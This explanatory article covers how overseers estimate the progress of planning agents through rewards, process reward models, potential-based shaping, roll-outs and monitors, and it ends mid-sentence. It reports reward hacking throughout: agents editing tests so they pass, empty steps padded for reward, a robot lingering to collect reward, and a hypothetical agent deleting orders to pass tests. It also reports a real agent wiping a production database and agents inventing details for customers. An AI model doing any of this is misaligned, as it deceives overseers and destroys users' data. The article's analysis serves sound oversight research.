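# Overseeing learned planning agents with estimates of their progress

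## The problem of supervising an agent that plans

A learned planning agent is a trained system that chooses its actions for what they will lead to later. Some play board games or steer robots. Others are language models that write software, operate a browser or manage records through a long chain of tool calls. Reinforcement learning trains these agents by adjusting them until their actions earn a high reward, a number that scores how well they did. An agent's overseers, the people in charge of it, have to decide when to reward, correct or stop it. If a task takes hundreds of steps or lies outside what the overseers know, they cannot judge each step themselves, so they rely on an estimate of progress. This is any score, produced during the work, that is meant to show how far the agent has come or how likely it is to succeed.

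Suppose a shop asks a language-model agent to move its 10,000 order records to a new database. The goal is that every order stays correct and readable. The shop can't measure that directly, so it tracks a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. Its proxy is the share of twenty automatic tests that pass. After the first bulk copy, fifteen pass. One of the failing tests opens every order in the new database, and it fails because the copy garbled the accented letters in 300 orders. If the agent converts those letters to the right encoding, the test passes and the shop can read 300 more orders. If the agent deletes the 300 orders instead, the test also passes, because every order still in the database opens. Deleting them doesn't make any other test fail, since none of the twenty counts the orders, so the share of tests passed rises from 75 to 80 percent either way.

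### Policy, value and advantage

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action $a_t$. It takes the state $s_t$, the situation at step $t$, and assigns a probability to each possible action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to a success, a failure or a time limit. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents with long tasks, call it an episode. Written out, it is a sequence of states and actions:

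$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$$

What counts as the state depends on the system. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, defines it as the query $q$ together with the text $o$ that the model has produced so far:

$$s_t = [q, o_{<t}]$$

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents with tools, draws a finer distinction between the history that the model can see and the state of its environment, which reaches the model only through its tools' replies. In the shop, the history is a transcript of commands and outputs, and the environment's state is the contents of the two databases. An overseer who reads only the transcript may therefore miss something that a test on the databases would catch.

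The value of a state is the reward that a given policy can expect from there on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as the expected sum of all rewards along the run. Where the only reward $R$ comes at the end, as in *Limite 1B*, the sum shrinks to a single term:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_t = s]$$

If $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is simply the probability of success. The action-value is the same expectation with the next action fixed, after which the policy takes over again:

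$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

The advantage is the difference between them, that is, how much better or worse this action is than what the policy does on average in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose that when the shop's agent finds the garbled letters, it converts them three times out of four and deletes the orders otherwise. When it converts the letters, it finishes the job correctly in 90 percent of runs. When it deletes the orders, it still finishes correctly in 10 percent of runs, because it occasionally notices the loss and copies the orders again. The value of the state is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Converting has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 and deleting has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6, though both raise the share of tests passed by five percentage points.

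Value depends on both the state and the agent's policy. A more careful agent that always compares its copy with the original would have a higher value in the same state. An estimate that is accurate for one agent can therefore be wrong for its successor, even if the task has not changed.

### Where the plan is

How an agent plans determines what an overseer can inspect. A system that plans by explicit search uses a model of its environment to predict where different sequences of actions would lead before it acts. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero both plan this way. AlphaZero's model is the known rules of the game, and MuZero learns its model. The search produces a tree of the moves it considered, with a score for each.

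Other systems plan inside the network, without running a separate search program. Training on tasks that reward foresight can produce internal activity that represents future moves, as researchers have found in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Such a plan exists only as patterns of numbers, so an overseer needs special tools to read it.

A language model can write down a plan, act on it and revise it. Chen and colleagues describe practices ranging from writing a full plan before the first action to planning one step at a time and observing each result before planning the next. They link the choice to how predictable the environment is, but concede that no study has cleanly tested this link. One study in their survey found that, on well-defined data tasks, writing a full plan and revising it when needed was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used between a third and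 half as much text. A written plan is easy to read, but the agent doesn't have to follow it, and a plan made before the agent has acted in the environment often contains steps that turn out to be impossible. Language models can also be combined with search, as in Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that searches over partial solutions written by a language model.

### Why the final result is too little to go on

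The simplest way to supervise any of these agents is outcome feedback, which means scoring the result at the end of a run. Process feedback scores the steps along the way, and a process reward model is trained to do that scoring. Outcome feedback requires little effort from the overseer and works well enough on short tasks, but it is too sparse on long ones.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows the shortage in its arithmetic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ receives an advantage by comparison with the rest of the group:

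$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and every step of an attempt gets the same $A_i$. If all attempts fail, every numerator is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Ma and colleagues point out two other problems. In a group with some successes, a failed attempt that completed half the task gets the same negative score as one that completed none of it. Within an attempt, a step that moved the task forward gets the same credit as one that only looked something up.

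The last of these losses, about when progress happened, seems to do the most harm. Ma and colleagues trained language models on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several applications. With outcome rewards alone, their smallest model completed 66.3 percent of the standard test tasks. Adding the final share of passed checks to each attempt's total score did not improve the result (65.4 percent), but also crediting each gain to the step that produced it raised it to 71.5 percent. For their largest model, the same change added only about two points, and with three training runs per setting, that smaller difference is not very reliable.

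The result also comes late. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most agent tasks return a single number once the run is over, and that it is hard to trace this number to the decisions that produced it. Errors accumulate in the meantime. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, completes 100 steps without an error in about 37 percent of runs. If it makes a mistake at step 5, an overseer who waits for the end learns of it after the agent has built 95 more steps on it. Chen and colleagues treat independent errors as a useful baseline that real runs often violate. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it breaks down and rarely recovers, and an overseer would want to know about these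 early.

An agent can cause harm before it finishes a task, and scoring the final result can't undo that harm. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) that a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The cloud provider's interface then wiped the backups. This account comes from the company's founder, so the division of blame may be open to dispute.

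Less visible violations occur even in runs that count as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three language models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Between 27 and 78 percent of the reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking a company rule or giving the customer a made-up detail. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge was GPT-5, one of the three models examined. Cao and colleagues did check 131 cases by hand, and they also found faults in the benchmark.

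The outcome score may also be wrong. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches with automatic tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have entered the project. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68 percent of human patches that the projects had merged. Because the agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model dates from 2025, the finding is better evidence about how well the tests measure a patch's quality than about what agents can do.

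Sometimes the tests themselves are at fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. An agent can also make the measurement worse, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of systems that edit test cases so that they always pass. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high measured reward by behaving in a way the designer did not want.

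Process feedback helps with the scarcity and lateness. It can also catch some harm early, but a step's score is also a proxy and may miss the same things as a score for the result. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), from internal use of a model built for very long tasks, that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Step-level judgement is also expensive. Chen and colleagues note that the reference study of step-by-step supervision, on mathematics problems, required 800,000 human labels.

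This is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how to keep supervision reliable when people cannot check the work unaided. In recursive reward modelling, models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable evaluators help train more capable systems. In debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a human judges the outcome. Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one. The evidence for these methods is uneven. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the effect named in its title for training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites earlier work in which weak models could judge stronger ones only until the gap in ability grew too large. *Trustworthy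 Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and process reward models for agents in production, partly because open-ended work often lacks steps with checkable answers.

### Four uses of an estimate, and what an error does in each

Overseers use estimates of progress to reward an agent in training, guide its search, raise an alarm while it is running and report to a person. The same estimate can serve all four purposes, but its errors cause different harm in each.

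When an estimate is used as a reward, its errors shape the policy and so last beyond the run in which they occur. If the shop rewarded its agent for each gain in tests passed, deletion would receive as much reward as conversion. Because deletion always makes the test pass and conversion sometimes fails, training might well come to favour deletion, in this migration and in every later one. An error that raises the score by the same amount in every attempt is harmless under GRPO, which subtracts the mean. The dangerous errors are those that overrate a kind of behaviour the agent can learn to repeat.

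In a search, the estimate ranks candidate plans and the agent carries out the highest-ranked one. The policy doesn't change, so an error leads to only one bad choice, though that choice may be ruinous. Only the order of the scores matters. But picking the highest of many scores favours plans that the estimate overrates, and this risk grows as the agent compares more candidates. In a search guided by the shop's tests, conversion and deletion would tie, and the search might choose between them by cost.

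A live alarm depends on the level of the estimate. A monitor, an automated system that reads the agent's actions, reasoning or internal activity, compares the estimate with a threshold to decide whether to pause the run or call a person. If it wrongly raises an alarm on one step in a hundred, a 500-step run will have about five needless interruptions, and people soon learn to dismiss them. If it misses a real problem, the 300 orders may be lost. An alarm that goes off when the share of tests passed falls would miss the deletion, because the deletion raises that share. OpenAI's own monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

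A progress report doesn't change the agent or its run, and affects the outcome only through the person who reads it. That person must therefore understand what the number means. If it is a forecast, 80 percent should come true in about eight cases out of ten, but "80 percent of tests pass" is not a forecast of that kind. Even careful judges can give figures that are easy to misread. METR's maintainers rated the human patches at about 90 percent progress, on average, towards something they would merge, and merged 68 percent of them. Readers also tend to stop checking once they see a reassuring figure. A shop owner who reads that all twenty tests pass may wipe the old database, which holds the only remaining copy of the 300 orders.

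## Choosing what an estimate of progress should measure

An estimate of progress could track the share of tests passed, the time or distance left, the probability of success, or the change in that probability from one step to the next. The same step can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, and an agent trained on the wrong one may learn to do work that doesn't help complete the task.

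### Milestones, distance and the chance of success

Counting milestones takes little work and is easy to explain. It works well when an agent can hardly reach the milestones without doing the task. But a plain count weights every milestone equally and leaves out work between them. An agent that is halfway through writing a converter for the 300 garbled orders scores no higher than one that stopped after the previous milestone. The count also leaves out any damage that the milestones don't cover, such as the loss of deleted orders.

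Distance is a finer measure, such as the gap in centimetres between a robot arm's gripper and an object, but it is misleading on tasks that need a detour. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the log-in page takes the agent away from the comment page, so a distance measure treats this necessary step as lost progress. Time left has a different weakness, since a run two minutes from its end may be about to fail.

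The probability of success works in all these cases. It rises when the web agent opens the log-in page, and it falls from 0.7 to 0.1 when the shop's agent deletes the orders. But nobody can observe it directly, so it has to be estimated, often from roll-outs, which are continuations of a run from a given state. Roll-outs take a lot of compute.

Even an exact probability of success is a poor grade for a single step. Suppose one step takes a run from 0.8 to 0.7 and another takes a different run from 0.2 to 0.4. Grading each step by the value of the state it leads to gives the harmful step 0.7 and the helpful one 0.4, because the harmful step gets credit for the good position that earlier steps created. Subtracting the value before the step removes this credit and leaves −0.1 and +0.2. If the action fully determines the next state, this difference is the advantage.

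*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same problem affects beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few. In its example, the search holds two partial solutions with values of about 0.6 and 0.3, and tries three next steps from each. The steps from the stronger solution lead to values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, and those from the weaker one lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. If the search keeps the two results with the highest values, it keeps 0.70 and 0.55, even though the step to 0.55 lowered the value. It discards the weaker solution just after a step that raised its value by 0.20.

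Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the search continues. If the agent had to finish alone from the chosen state, 0.55 would be better than 0.50, and it would be right to choose by value. But the search will go on selecting among later steps, so a second approach that is improving may be worth more than a small lead. A live alarm should also use the value itself, because a run with a 0.1 chance of success needs attention even if its last step gained 0.05. The change in value is better for crediting a step.

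### Whose chance of success

Because value depends on the policy, a designer has to decide whose chance of success to measure. The obvious choice is the agent's own. Setlur and colleagues argue for a separate policy, which they call the prover. The prover takes over from the agent's unfinished work, and a step counts as progress if it makes the prover more likely to succeed. With $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\mu$ for the prover's, they score an action by

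$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The first term is the agent's own expected outcome, the second is progress under the prover, and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts.

The agent can't usefully serve as its own prover in reinforcement learning. Its advantage is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ minus $V^{\pi}(s)$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change which actions training favours. Adding the advantage to the reward therefore only adds a second copy of $Q^{\pi}$, and on average training would push the agent in the same direction as the outcome reward alone.

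A very capable prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any mistake. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One step correctly eliminates y, and another wrongly concludes that 10x + 9y = 25. A very strong prover reaches x = 1, y = 7 after either step, because it detects the error and starts again, so both steps get an advantage of zero. A more limited prover builds on the false equation and gets the wrong answer, so its chance of success differs between the two steps. A prover that is too weak fails after both, so the advantages are again zero.

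Their theorem makes this more precise. If $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the learning rate, one small update improves the agent's average value by at least

$$c\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}[A^{\mu}(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)]\right)$$

The first term is large when the prover's advantages differ widely among the actions the agent might take. The second is positive when the prover and the agent tend to agree about which actions are good, and negative when they disagree. The bound does not require the prover to be better than the agent. The theorem assumes exact advantages and a policy that can be adjusted separately in every state, so it is only a guide for neural networks.

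A simple way to get a suitable prover is to let the agent try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If a perfect checker picks that attempt, the prover's chance of success is

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi}(s,a))^K$$

Suppose an agent would succeed with probability 0.1 from one step and 0.2 from another. With four attempts from each, the chances of at least one success are 0.34 and 0.59, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25. With 32 attempts, the chances are 0.97 and 0.999, and the gap shrinks to about 0.03. In experiments with the smallest of three Gemma 2 language models, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

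To use these scores at scale, Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict them on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Beam search guided by the predictions was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the simpler method of sampling complete solutions and picking the one an outcome reward model rates highest. It was also more computationally efficient, by 1.5 to 5 times according to the abstract but 5 to 10 times according to the results section, so the lower range is safer to rely on. For the largest agent, which had 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one.

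In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by about seven points for the 2-billion-parameter model and by six or seven for the 9-billion one. Earlier attempts to use automatically trained process rewards in this way had gained only one or two points. The smallest model was the best prover for both agents, even though both soon outperformed it at the task.

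The smaller agent also needed only a sixth as many training iterations to match the result of outcome rewards. The reduction in computation was smaller, about 2.4 times, because the system scored every step separately. That figure covers only the reinforcement learning, not the training of the progress model, which took roughly ten times as much data as training an outcome model. These results come from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and from models that are now old and small.

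Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's value instead of its advantage. The agent learned to begin every solution by announcing that it would rephrase the problem, and then often got the answer wrong. A strong prover is likely to succeed both before and after such an empty step, so the agent is rewarded for the step when the reward is based on value, but not when it is based on the change in value.

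They also tested a version of time left, giving a strong prover less credit the more steps it needed to finish. This might have rewarded the agent for work that saved the prover steps, but it did worse than the plain advantage of a weaker prover. The strong prover tended to write its own solution from the beginning instead of using the agent's work, so it needed about as many steps wherever it started.

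### Promise and progress in agents that act

Unlike many steps in a mathematical solution, actions on a website usually aren't plainly right or wrong, because an agent that clicks the wrong link can go back. Xi and colleagues therefore trained a process reward model on two quantities, which they call promise and progress. Promise is the probability of success after an action, and progress is the change in that probability since the previous action.

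Their model $M$ gives one number for each action. Training compares it with a label $\hat{Q}$ and penalises two kinds of error. Leaving out constant factors, the loss for the action at step $t$ is

$$(M_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\right]^2$$

The first part is the error in promise and the second is the error in progress. Suppose the labels for two consecutive actions are 0.5 and 0.6. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.5 miss each label by only 0.1, but they fall by 0.1 where the labels rise by 0.1, and the second part penalizes that difference.

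The values are those of the agent's own policy, not of a separate prover. A search guided by the model ranks actions by $M$, which is still an estimate of value. The progress term makes differences between neighbouring estimates more accurate, but the search still ranks a step that lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.7 above one that raises it from 0.2 to 0.4.

The labels come from complete runs and from the model's own predictions, a technique called temporal-difference learning. At each step the method calculates how far the new prediction, plus any reward received, departs from the previous prediction:

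$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The label for an action is then the previous prediction plus a weighted sum of this surprise and all the later ones:

$$\hat{Q}_t = M_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}$$

The weight $\lambda$, which Xi and colleagues set to 0.95, controls how much later prediction errors affect earlier labels. The label for the last action is the outcome. The method needs no extra roll-outs from the middle of a run.

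They tested the model in a simulated web shop (WebShop), a grid world with written instructions (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, in the widest search they tried, which kept eight partial runs and considered eight actions from each. The figures are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards.

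| Score that guided the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value of each step, without the progress term | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains on WebShop and TextCraft are large. The difference of 0.7 on BabyAI could easily be chance, since each environment has only 90 to 100 test tasks. In a narrower search with a smaller model, AgentPRM did slightly worse on BabyAI than the model without the progress term. Removing the progress term from AgentPRM itself reduced performance, which is more direct evidence that the term helps.

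The comparison with roll-out labels is harder to interpret because the two methods differed in whose success they measured as well as in how they estimated it. The temporal-difference labels did better on WebShop, with 76.0 against 70.5 percent in the widest search, and used about half as much generated text. But the roll-out method marked an action as successful if any of 16 continuations succeeded, so it measured how often an agent with 16 attempts and a perfect checker would succeed. An action from which the real agent succeeds one time in ten would get a positive label about 81 percent of the time.

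Xi and colleagues, like Setlur and colleagues, calculate progress as the change in value from one state to the next. This change equals the action's advantage only if the action alone determines the next state. On a live website, a page may fail to load through no fault of the agent, and a drop in value from 0.6 to 0.3 then reflects bad luck as well as the quality of the action.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

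Paying an agent for progress could teach it to pursue the estimate and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of payment that avoids this, known as potential-based reward shaping. A designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives every state a number, such as an estimate of progress. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

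$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $N$ steps, the additional rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because the agent gains each one on arriving and loses it on leaving. If the potential is zero where the run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions can't affect the starting state, so this term is the same for every policy and doesn't change which policy is best.

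Suppose an estimate of progress goes 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, with $\gamma = 1$. The shaping rewards are +0.2, −0.2 and +0.2, which total 0.2, the same as the agent would receive for going from 0.4 to 0.6 once. If the designer rewards gains and ignores losses, the total is 0.4, and each further drop and recovery adds 0.2. The shop's agent could collect this extra reward by garbling the letters and converting them again.

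Klassen (2016) describes a similar case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Leaving out the discount factor causes a smaller version of the same problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the rider gains 0.2 moving towards the goal and loses only 0.18 in discounted terms on the way back, so each circle still yields a net gain.

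The guarantee also depends on how a run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, an agent coming from a state with zero potential gets 1,000 for entering the worse state and 110 for entering the better one. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every run, including runs cut off by a time limit, removes the problem. An agent that stops halfway then loses what it gained for getting there, so a designer who wants to reward half-finished work for its own sake must include that in the outcome reward.

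The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the shop uses the share of tests passed as its potential, starting from 0.75, and gives a reward of 1 at the end if every order is really correct. The expected total reward is then 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 for converting the letters and 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.65 for deleting the orders. Deleting the orders still earns the agent 0.05 when the test passes, but the agent loses it at the end. The difference between the two actions is 0.8, the same as without shaping.

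Above all, the outcome reward has to be right. If the shop gives the final reward whenever all twenty tests pass, shaping preserves the best policy for passing tests, and that policy may include deletion. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed their tests, which shows how much this condition can matter.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns or what policy it has if training stops early. A poor potential can misdirect the agent for a long time, while a good one speeds up its learning. If the potential equals the value under the best possible policy, the agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler added rewards without the guarantee.

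Setlur and colleagues present their prover's advantage as a form of potential-based shaping, with the prover's value as the potential. The potential of a finished answer equals its outcome rather than zero, but including it would only give the outcome more weight. But the update in their paper credits each step only with its own advantage under the prover. Exact shaping would also include the advantages of all later steps, and these would cancel out the prover's effect on the average update. The prover's influence therefore comes from departing from exact shaping, and the guarantee doesn't cover that departure. Suppose the agent would succeed with probability 0.9 after one action and 0.8 after another, while the prover gives them advantages of −0.1 and +0.1. Multiplying the advantages by $\alpha = 3$, the value used for the 9-billion-parameter agent, and adding them to the probabilities gives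 scores of 0.6 and 1.1, so the worse action gets the higher score. This is why the prover mustn't disagree too much with the agent.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original formula. Its method prompts GPT-4o, a language model, to divide a robot task into subtasks and write a short program that calculates overall progress from the robot's state. This progress value is the potential, and the robot's reward is the discounted change in it at every step, plus a bonus for success. The robot also receives a description of the current subtask. Because the program runs on its own, training doesn't require calls to the language model.

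In tests on simulated robot arms, with five random seeds per experiment, the method succeeded almost every time on two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright. The comparison methods succeeded less than 15 percent of the time on these tasks. Replacing its progress reward with one that experts had written for the environment made the results considerably worse.

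Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the robot at each step for its level of progress instead of the change in progress. The total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose at first and then fell. A robot can keep collecting this reward by lingering in an almost finished state, just as the mathematics agent, when rewarded for value, collected reward for an empty first step.

Their proof of the guarantee leaves out the condition on how runs end. The omission probably did little harm in runs that reached the 500-step limit, because their usual discount factor of 0.99 gives the final potential a weight of only about 0.007. The larger limitation is that the method is untested outside robotics. A program can easily calculate progress when a simulator supplies the position of every object, but in other domains it may be much harder for a language model to write down what counts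 as progress.

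## Producing the estimate and testing it before use

When nobody can write a program that calculates progress directly, overseers must get the estimate from human labels, repeated attempts, a solver, another model, or a comparison of the agent with an earlier version of itself. The work required ranges from one or two extra passes through a network to tens of thousands of attempts for a single run.

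### Human labels

In early work, people labeled each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared step labels with final-answer labels in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Both led to about the same share of right answers, but step labels led to fewer right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected the 800,000 labels mentioned earlier for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They found that a model trained on step labels picked out correct solutions to competition problems better than one trained on final answers.

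Labels of this kind record whether a step is correct, but a correct step, such as announcing that one will rephrase the problem, may achieve nothing. In agent tasks, the labeller also has to foresee an action's consequences. Someone reading the shop's transcript can see that a command removed 300 orders, but may not know whether they were duplicates. Coarse scales make labelling easier. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic scoring for robots, used five levels of progress because people label these more consistently than a continuous scale.

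### Roll-outs and milestones

Roll-outs replace a person's opinion with a count. An overseer saves a state, lets the agent continue from it $n$ times and takes the share of successes as the state's value. If the true value is $p$, this share has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To score a step, the overseer needs the difference between two such values, and the errors of both contribute:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} \quad \text{when both values are near } 0.5$$

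A difference of 0.05 equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.025, which requires $n = 0.5 / 0.025^2 = 800$ roll-outs per state. Labelling every step of a 100-step run to this precision takes about 80,000 roll-outs. Even then, if the true difference is 0.05, the measured difference will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below 0.05 as above it. With 1,600 roll-outs per state, it will exceed two standard errors about 80 percent of the time.

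Large differences take far fewer roll-outs to detect. A change of 0.2 needs only 50 roll-outs per state by the same rule, and about ten would usually reveal the drop from 0.7 to 0.1 when the shop's agent deletes the orders. Designers can also train a model on many noisy labels, so that the errors partly average out over similar states. It is then reasonable to use only a few roll-outs per state, as long as the labels contain some signal.

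Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, show what can happen when roll-outs provide too little information. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model to play games, and one of their comparison methods estimated the value of each state from three roll-outs. At a success rate of 0.5, such an estimate has a standard error of 0.29. On Sudoku, the untrained model solved no test puzzles, so nearly all roll-outs probably failed and gave almost every state the same value, zero. After training with these values, the model still solved none, while a model trained on outcomes alone solved 29 percent. Because the method used only three roll-outs per state, this result is a weak test of roll-outs in general.

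An overseer must also be able to restore the saved state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents send emails and delete files, and nobody can undo these actions to try something else. A sandbox copy avoids the problem if it behaves like the real system. Any fault in the final check also carries over into the count, however many roll-outs the overseer runs.

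Success may also be too rare to estimate by counting. An agent that succeeds on average once in 1,000 roll-outs has a 37 percent chance of failing 1,000 in a row. The milestone method splits the task into stages, runs the agent from the start of each stage and multiplies the success rates. If three stages each have a success rate of 0.1, the estimate is 0.001, and 100 roll-outs per stage are enough for a rough figure.

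Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested this method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). It made the estimates less noisy but underestimated agents' true success rates on many realistic tasks, which they attribute to its restrictive assumptions. The multiplication is correct only if every successful run passes through every milestone and each stage starts from a state typical of the runs that get that far. The first condition fails when an agent reaches the goal by a route that skips a milestone.

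The second condition fails when a good start helps with everything that follows. Suppose half of all runs begin with a sound approach and pass each of two stages with probability 0.9, while the other half pass each with probability 0.1. The true success rate is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. If the overseer tests the stages separately and the agent chooses its approach afresh each time, each stage has a success rate of 0.5 and the product is 0.25. This underestimate matters most when the overseer wants to know whether an agent can do something dangerous.

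### Solvers and database checks

For some tasks, a program called a solver can work out the best next move. Yuan and colleagues used solvers to score moves in three games. They gave a move +1 if it was among the solver's preferred moves, 0 if it was legal but not preferred, and −1 if it was illegal. In Sokoban, the solver searched for the shortest solutions, and the preferred moves were the ones that began them. In Minesweeper, it listed the mine layouts consistent with the visible board, and the preferred moves were squares that could not hold a mine or, if there were none, the least risky guess.

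The Minesweeper solver scores moves without using the locations of the hidden mines, so a sensible guess gets +1 even if it hits one. This separates the quality of the decision from luck, which an outcome score for a single run can't do. Luck matters in this game, since the solver itself won only 78.6 percent of its games.

With these scores, Yuan and colleagues' model solved 28 percent of Sokoban puzzles, 81 percent of Sudokus and 33 percent of Minesweeper boards, compared with 12, 29 and 4 percent when trained on outcomes alone. Other differences between the methods could also have contributed to the gain. Yuan and colleagues' method sampled four actions in each state and carried out one of those the solver rated highest, which led the agent into more promising positions. The two methods also used different amounts of computation.

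The scores come from a solver, but they are coarse. In Sokoban, a harmless detour and pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck for good both score 0, because both moves are legal. Few tasks that need a language-model agent have a solver. For customer service, Yuan and colleagues used an expert language model instead of a solver. The trained agent improved on held-out tasks, but the expert model can make mistakes that an exhaustive search can't.

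Checking the state of the environment takes less effort. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a paper on simulated websites for training agents, translates each task's requirements into conditions on the site's database and calculates progress from them. It compares this score with one that rewards visible activity, such as clicks and form edits, and with a language model's assessment of the rendered page. Checking the database takes little effort once someone has written the conditions. The typical error is a missing condition, such as the order count, which none of the shop's twenty tests includes.

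### Asking a model, or comparing two

A prompted judge is a language model that receives the task and the run so far and returns a score. It needs no training, uses one call per judgement and works on almost any task. However, it may accept a plausible account of the work without checking it.

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next. The program therefore rewarded movement and could not detect that the robot was doing the opposite of the task.

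Oh and colleagues propose a score that needs no judge at all. Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and penalises the agent for moving away from it. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the agent maximises

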